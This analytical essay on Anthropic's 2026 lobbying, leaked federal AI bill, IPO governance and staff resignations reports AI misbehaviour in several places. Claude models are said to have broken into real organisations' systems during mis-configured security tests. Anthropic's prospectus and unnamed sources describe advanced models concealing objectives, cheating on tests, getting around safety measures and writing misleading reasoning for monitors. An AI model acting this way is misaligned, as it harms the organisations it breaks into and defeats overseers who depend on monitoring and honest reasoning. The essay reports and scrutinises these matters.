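Anthropic has since supported stronger bills in other states. In September 2026 Massachusetts was considering a requirement that large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with both rivals about it.

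### Political spending

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch the political committee Leading the Future in 2025. It announced $125 million in funds for that year and opposes candidates who favour strict state AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates on the other side. OpenAI says that Brockman acts for himself, and a personal donation is not company policy. But he is one of the company's two most prominent leaders and benefits from its success.

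Anthropic's $20 million donation was large by political standards but small for a company that raised $30 billion from investors the same month. The donation supports Anthropic's claim about which side it is on, but it is weaker evidence of how much the company would sacrifice, since most of the bills at issue required little that it was not already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent roughly $3 million on direct lobbying of the federal government in 2025, and Google spent several times as much.

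### The leaked federal bill

Companies have disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for it in early 2025. That summer, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI rules for ten years without replacing them with a federal law. In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to override the states unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

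In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier labs and their models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

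The government could then seek to block the model, but only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the department would have to ask a federal court to block the model.

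If an evaluator concluded that a model had a 5% chance of helping someone cause a deadly epidemic within two years, most people would want the government to be able to stop its release. But a court might well decide that a small chance spread over two years is not an "imminent" danger.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on subjects such as publishing test results and reporting incidents, which are central to SB 53. States would have kept their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their ordinary liability rules. The draft was unclear about whether states could still set standards for evaluators or require a lab to be able to shut down a model, so Cimino promised to rewrite that part. The draft might therefore have overridden the kind of evaluator law that Anthropic was supporting in Massachusetts.

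### The criticism and Anthropic's explanations

Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under current law, and that it read as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns.

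The FRONTIER Act is a fairly low standard of comparison. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft from the Act's sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's version was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

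*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino defended the draft point by point. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and preemption was necessary to win over some members of Congress. He also said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and compared it with emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is limited, unlike a loss of control over AI. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, and suspects that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of giving the government that power.

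Anthropic had reasons to fear abuse. By October, the administration had labeled it a security risk and forced it to withdraw two models overnight. A lab could sincerely want courts to supervise those officials. This justifies judicial review, but it doesn't justify a rule that lets the government act only when danger is imminent. Congress could require a judge's approval and still let the judge block a model whose danger was serious but not imminent. Because the imminence rule also protects a frontier lab's revenue, commercial motives are a more plausible explanation for that rule than for the role the draft gives the courts.

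The company's account of the document changed. In October a spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny. In December Amodei wrote that the text was not really a bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that, by his account, some congressional offices had asked for the company's ideas in legislative language, and his team went further than it was supposed to. He took responsibility for the mistakes, conceded that the preemption clause was too broad, and said he had never read the draft.

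That last admission is believable and makes deliberate deception by Amodei less likely, but it is also worrying. Amodei says he drafted much of Anthropic's 2024 position himself, yet in 2026 his staff gave Congress a text on the same subject that he had not checked. If nobody senior compares what the lobbyists offer with what the company believes, legislators' preferences and the company's commercial interests can shape those offers without anyone deciding that they should.

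### A floor for the states

Amodei took a firmer position in his late November essay. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be able to adopt stricter rules on most subjects. The government's power to block models would apparently no longer depend on an imminent danger. Companies that complied with the rules, including the proposed speed limit on self-improving AI, would still be liable for harm. These proposals reverse the October draft on its two most disputed points and differ greatly from what Anthropic asked of California in 2024.

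The timing has more than one possible explanation. AI had become much more capable since 2024, and the criticism in October was severe. But Democrats had also won both houses of Congress in November, which made Republican support for preemption less valuable. Taking a firm stand on states' powers therefore probably meant giving up less at the end of November than in September.

Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI answered that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation and that people should now judge them by their actions. Amodei responded with his December post, promising that Anthropic would support the measures in his essay and that he would personally lobby for them in the coming months, according to *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Some readers of the post asked why the head of a private company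 was drafting laws at all and accused him of trying to suppress freely available models that compete with his own, 华尔街见闻 reports. The bills that Anthropic supports in 2027, and the amendments it asks for, will be much better evidence of its commitment to these measures than the essay or the post.

### The letter about Claude's break-ins

Legislators can write sensible rules about losing control of AI only if companies describe their failures accurately. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

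Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, according to Calvin's list of complaints in Mowshowitz. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

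The letter was defensible in a narrow sense, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them and Anthropic found no sign that they were trying to hide what they did in these cases. But the configuration error explains only how Claude reached real systems, not why it carried on when the evidence suggested that they were real. A legislator worried about losing control would most need to know the second. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Correcting it counts in Anthropic's favour, though the original wording played down the kind of danger that the company was founded to warn about.

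## Anthropic's stock market listing and who controls the company

Anthropic was still privately held when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Shareholders in a listed company can usually vote out directors who give up profits. Anthropic designed its share structure to prevent this, and the structure gives most of the power to its seven founders and a small group of trustees.

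### Five classes of shares

It matters who chooses the directors of a public benefit corporation, because the directors decide how to weigh profit against the company's public purpose and, as Anthropic notes in its prospectus, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
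| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

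Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A single Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote. They would keep that majority even if they gave away 98% of their shares or the company issued more stock. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share expires once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the board.

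Founder control of this kind is common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate Anthropic's founders from outside shareholders. Founders of companies without a safety mission want the same protection, so the Class F share is little evidence that Anthropic has such a mission.

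The Trust is much more unusual. Its members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety, and none of the four is best known for work on AI safety. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024.

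The trustees elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which might protect the mission or make the Trust less independent.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

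Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. If he is right, the Trust can control the board only as long as the people it is supposed to supervise allow it.

The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Mowshowitz's summary of the filing doesn't include a voting threshold or procedure. The prospectus's cover pages say that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions, but they don't list the "certain limited matters" on which employees vote. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported in September that the employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), in the newsletter Popular AI, describes them as votes on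 specified protections. Neither describes a power to overrule the trustees, though employees would come close to having one if they could vote to waive a protection for the Trust.

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could override the trustees and change the Trust's powers without their consent. Shortly before the listing, the LessWrong user loops looked for this mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and did not find it (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The certificate required the Trust's own consent to turn its share into an ordinary one. The post infers that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

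There is a reasonable case for some kind of override, since without one, nobody could remove trustees who became reckless or corrupt. But founders and employees are a poor choice to settle a dispute over profits, because they would have more money at stake than almost anyone else and the founders would often be a party to it.

### Who could delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should bring in $1 billion a month, and its safety researchers ask for a four-month delay. The delay would cost $4 billion, nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

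If Amodei agrees with the researchers, he can probably delay the launch. Shareholders don't normally vote on release dates, and the founders could defeat a resolution demanding the launch. Delaware law does let investors with as little as $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares sue over how its directors balanced the competing interests. But the directors have done their duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that no sensible person would approve. A four-month delay on safety grounds would almost certainly pass that test.

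If Amodei wants to launch, the researchers have a much harder task. The trustees can't order a delay because, according to Popular AI, they have no authority over daily management and strategy under the prospectus. They could ask the four directors they elect to support one, and a 4–3 vote of the board would bind Amodei. That majority requires the Trust to have filled all four seats. In early October one was vacant, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have decided a 3–3 vote. The trustees could also replace directors who refused to support a delay, but the model might be on sale before the new ones took their seats.

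The board might never vote on such a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on one, whereas the OpenAI foundation's safety committee has written authority to halt a release. Any board can overrule the chief executive it employs, but it has to learn of the disagreement in time. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which might help. When the company filed, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

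People outside the company could not sue to force the delay. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people its conduct affects, but Delaware law gives those people no right to enforce that duty. Someone the model injured could sue, but only after the injury. Employees could press for the delay by threatening to leave. OpenAI's staff made that threat in 2023, but they used it to get their chief executive reinstated.

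Anthropic's structure therefore protects a chief executive who wants to be careful much better than it restrains one who does not.

### What Anthropic tells investors and the public

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also tells investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine this work. It adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

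These warnings don't include probabilities, though Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks this is because Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

In a speech on the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to bend to business pressure, but the prospectus commits the directors only to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If there is a conflict, a court will apply the wording in the prospectus and the certificate, not the speech. OpenAI's directors follow a stricter rule on safety and security issues, where they must consider only the mission.

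The prospectus and Amodei's essay differ most on AI building AI. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended prospectus on 2 November added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Four weeks later, Amodei asked for a law to limit self-improvement. A company can consistently want a limit on everyone while refusing to accept one alone, but the prospectus told investors mainly that self-improvement was necessary, while the essay told its readers mainly that it was dangerous.

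Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. By the end of November, however, the company had announced a delay to its next large training run, a more cautious step than its prospectus had led investors to expect.

### How far securities law explains the tone

An American company can be liable for a materially false or incomplete statement in its prospectus even if it did not intend to mislead anyone, so its lawyers prefer to include a warning when in doubt. In the chart that Mills published, Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words and Facebook's to 15,600. But the section in the prospectus of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not generally seen as an existential risk, ran to 50,400. The length of Anthropic's section is therefore poor evidence of unusual candour, though its statement that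 concern about existential risk exists "within our organization" goes beyond standard legal caution.

Securities law also limits what a company can say before it sells shares. In a short notice about its draft filing on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) cited the rule that covers such notices, which permits little more than the basic facts of a planned offering. These limits may explain some of the document's dryness, but not the decision to make self-improvement central to the business plan.

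In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, argues that the filing counts harms only as potential costs to Anthropic. For example, Anthropic warns that losses after a catastrophe might be more than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. For an investor, this means that the company could go bankrupt, but it also means that many victims might never receive compensation.

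Chakravorti reports that the risk section mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to everyone else. Some of his examples are a little unfair to Anthropic, including a Dutch fraud algorithm and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, because Anthropic had no part in either.

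Much of this criticism would apply to any prospectus, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors what could happen to their money. But Delaware already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Anthropic could include a serious account of harms to the public in that report without waiting for a new law. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than their results.

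### Computing bills and the share price

Anthropic has to meet large financial commitments regardless of the founders' votes. By the time of its amended filing, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that these run over the next two decades, which would average about $45 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

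Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss came partly from spending $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion on hand before the listing. That would cover nearly three years of the average commitment, so Anthropic could comfortably afford to delay one model by a few months. It could not so easily afford a general slowdown lasting several years, because it has signed contracts that make sense only if its sales keep growing.

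The share price puts more pressure on the staff than on the founders. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November. An employee who held $10 million of shares would have lost roughly $4 million in nine days. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, but employees can leave, and a rival can offer them shares that are still rising. Everyone at Anthropic who holds shares would now see them lose value as soon as the company announced a safety delay.

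### The public benefit fund and the founders' pledges

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has given its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. The shares were worth about $88 billion at the first day's close and would be worth $50 billion at a market value of $1 trillion. All other shareholders, including the founders, own correspondingly less. The gift is large even compared with those of other companies that give shares away. Google, for example, promised about 1% of its equity and profits to good causes when it listed in 2004.

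The fund is still not a check on the company, because Class N shares carry no votes that it could use to oppose a dangerous release. Its wealth also depends on Anthropic's share price, so anyone who cares about its charitable work has another reason to want the company to grow. OpenAI's foundation has the same conflict of interest, but it can at least appoint directors.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At a market value of $1 trillion, a founder's stake would be worth about $14 billion, and the remaining fifth would be worth almost $3 billion. The pledges reduce the founders' financial interest in a high share price but still leave it large. Because of the Class F share, giving the money away would not reduce their power. Anthropic's donation-matching programme accounted for $2 billion of the third quarter's charges, and without those charges the company would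 have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Whether the culture can survive the growth

A determined chief executive could get around most of the formal checks, so much depends on whether employees would object. Most of Anthropic's more than 5,000 staff must have joined after Claude became a commercial product. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

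As protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, Daniela Amodei said at the listing in New York that the company was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. A spokesperson told Nolan that "we remain true to our vision" of AI systems that put safety and humans at the centre. Both statements sound sincere, but a company whose culture had weakened would also make them.

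Anthropic's size has already limited what its staff can check for themselves. Since it revised its scaling policy in July 2026, the company has had to show its unredacted Risk Reports to only about 4% of employees. Leaks are a danger in a company of 5,000, and some of these reports could help an attacker. But an employee who doubts that a model is safe may now have to judge it from a redacted report.

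## Why staff join, protest and resign

Anthropic employees know much more about the company than outsiders do, even though most can no longer read its full Risk Reports. Staff at a frontier lab use models before the public can and hear how executives talk in private. Their testimony is some of the best available evidence about a lab's culture. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous a particular model is, or why executives made a decision, unless the witness was involved.

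The people who speak about these labs may also not be representative of their staff. If 20 of a company's 5,000 employees resign over safety in a year, they might be the only ones who are worried, or they might be the most willing to act among 2,000 who are. People who stay usually hold shares, which gives them a reason to believe that staying is right. Anonymous sources risk less by speaking, but readers can't tell whether a source runs a safety team or is repeating a rumour.

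### Reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funds AI safety research. Shortly before he started at Anthropic, he explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He wanted to help design Claude's character, and he later co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*. He also wanted to see for himself how a frontier lab works, after years of writing about such companies from a distance.

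He joined even though he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also wrote that Anthropic itself had "a serious chance" of causing or contributing to such an outcome. He thought no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and the most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. In his view, medical and economic benefits did not justify the current risk, and the only viable excuse for building superintelligence was that someone else might do it anyway.

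Carlsmith still thought Anthropic was probably good for the world. A frontier lab can share evidence of danger, improve industry practice and support regulation, and he considered Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. But he was wary of arguments that assumed it would do them even at a crippling commercial cost. He also thought a person could do good work inside a harmful organisation, so his decision did not depend entirely on his opinion of the company.

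He conceded that Anthropic might already employ too much of the AI safety community and that he was adding to the problem. This also affects the evidence, because the more safety researchers one company employs, the fewer independent experts there are to criticise it.

When Carlsmith posted the essay on LessWrong, a reader asked why someone in his role would accept shares that might lose value if he judged a model unsafe. He replied that the conflict was real, but that he planned to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and family. Another Anthropic employee wrote that share value was "a tiny tiny fraction" of what biased their thinking, and that colleagues' opinions and a stable, high-status job mattered more. A third person fairly objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. But if the employee is right, refusing shares would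 remove only a small part of the bias.

Carlsmith's essay is unusually good testimony because he wrote it before he started work at Anthropic and listed views that readers can later hold him to. He had shown it to Anthropic's communications staff, but they had agreed that he could write freely about AI and would need approval only for writing about his own work there. His reasons may not be typical, because few of Anthropic's other employees had spent years studying the danger before they joined.

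Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Every Anthropic candidate has a "culture interview". One recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares became worthless. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly said they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so many presumably know which answer to give, and the question probably screens out people who admit they want money more reliably than people who hide it.

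### How openly lab staff discuss the danger

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered AI systems that take over AI research and so speed up further progress. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

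All seven current lab employees said colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and encourage staff to think about them. Academics had often given the subject little thought, and one said raising it at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants attributed the difference to lab employees' first-hand experience of rapid progress. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join a lab, and that labs have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

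These answers count against the idea that frontier labs forbid talk of catastrophe. But automating research is also one of the labs' commercial goals, so some of this discussion is ordinary planning. The sample is small, and ten of the 25 people interviewed came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. An employee who was afraid to discuss the danger would probably have declined the interview. The answers also don't show whether executives act on what they hear.

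### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike publicly explained his resignation from OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it and to keep that agreement secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that April. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

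Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had already begun to correct its paperwork. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

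Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is almost no evidence that they were content. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic had stopped using them routinely and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

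On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including four current employees who signed anonymously, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

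California's 2025 law SB 53 gave staff part of what they wanted. It requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger. But the protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify.

### A resignation and a statement from inside

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he warned that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the company, to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry and return to Britain. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work but said he had not been in charge of all its safeguards.

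Like other witnesses, Sharma described pressure on values, but he did not name a decision he thought was wrong. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Nothing in his letter links his resignation to that change.

The largest staff action of 2026 was a request to government more than a protest. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". The signatories argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

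Dario Amodei signed the statement, as did at least four of his co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. An employee whose boss has signed takes no risk by signing too, and the request would require nothing of the companies until a government acted on it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

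The statement is therefore weak evidence of conflict inside the labs, but better evidence of what many people there are willing to say they believe. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that they were in a "deadly race" that no one would leave unilaterally.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

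A researcher who resigned from Anthropic thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that many executives expressed fear privately but softened their language for the press. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

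Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon complained that both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Coxon told Axios, for *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but since he criticised both companies, that stake gives little reason to doubt him. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. He thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh later shared this concern.

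Coxon is therefore a reasonable source on what his colleagues said and believed. His prediction of how Anthropic will behave under more pressure is informed, but he worked there briefly and not on alignment.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. It attributes much of the difference to current employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

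Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked about loss of control. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, while the survey set no time limit, so he is considerably more worried than the typical respondent was. His estimate is still a personal judgement, and he did not form it in response to Coxon. Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk.

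Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon in *Fortune* for not telling readers what to do. Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away, which shows that insiders can be badly wrong about timing. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts. The timing shows that he had planned the publicity, as most people with a public warning would, but it does not explain why colleagues with jobs to lose agreed with him.

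Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had been working on one before Coxon resigned. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

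### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

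The sources gave two technical reasons. First, labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

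Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned. Both could be true if he meant senior researchers and the sources meant business executives, or if executives are worried but still think they must compete. Mills does not identify the sources or their jobs, so outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right. Two dozen people are far too few to establish what "many" of the thousands of employees at these companies think, but enough that Mills is unlikely to have heard from only one disgruntled team.

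An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's first point matters because a lab might also keep a model internal for commercial reasons. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. The most common reason was that releasing them would help competitors, and the next was that labs would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research. A lab that withholds a model but uses it to build the next one, as Anthropic could with Mythos, still gets much of the competitive benefit, and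 much of the danger may remain.

### Which decisions staff changed

The change to OpenAI's exit agreements is the clearest success. Kokotajlo's refusal helped to expose a specific clause, and the company abandoned it within days of the first report. Altman said the correction was already under way, which may be true, but the publicity almost certainly made it faster and broader. The change also required little sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up the ability to silence former staff without losing a product, a customer or a training run.

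Staff have sometimes won larger concessions by acting together. Google let the Maven contract lapse after staff protests in 2018, and OpenAI's board reinstated Altman after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A lab can replace one researcher much more easily than hundreds. Coxon urged colleagues to call for "different conditions" but did not leave as part of a group.

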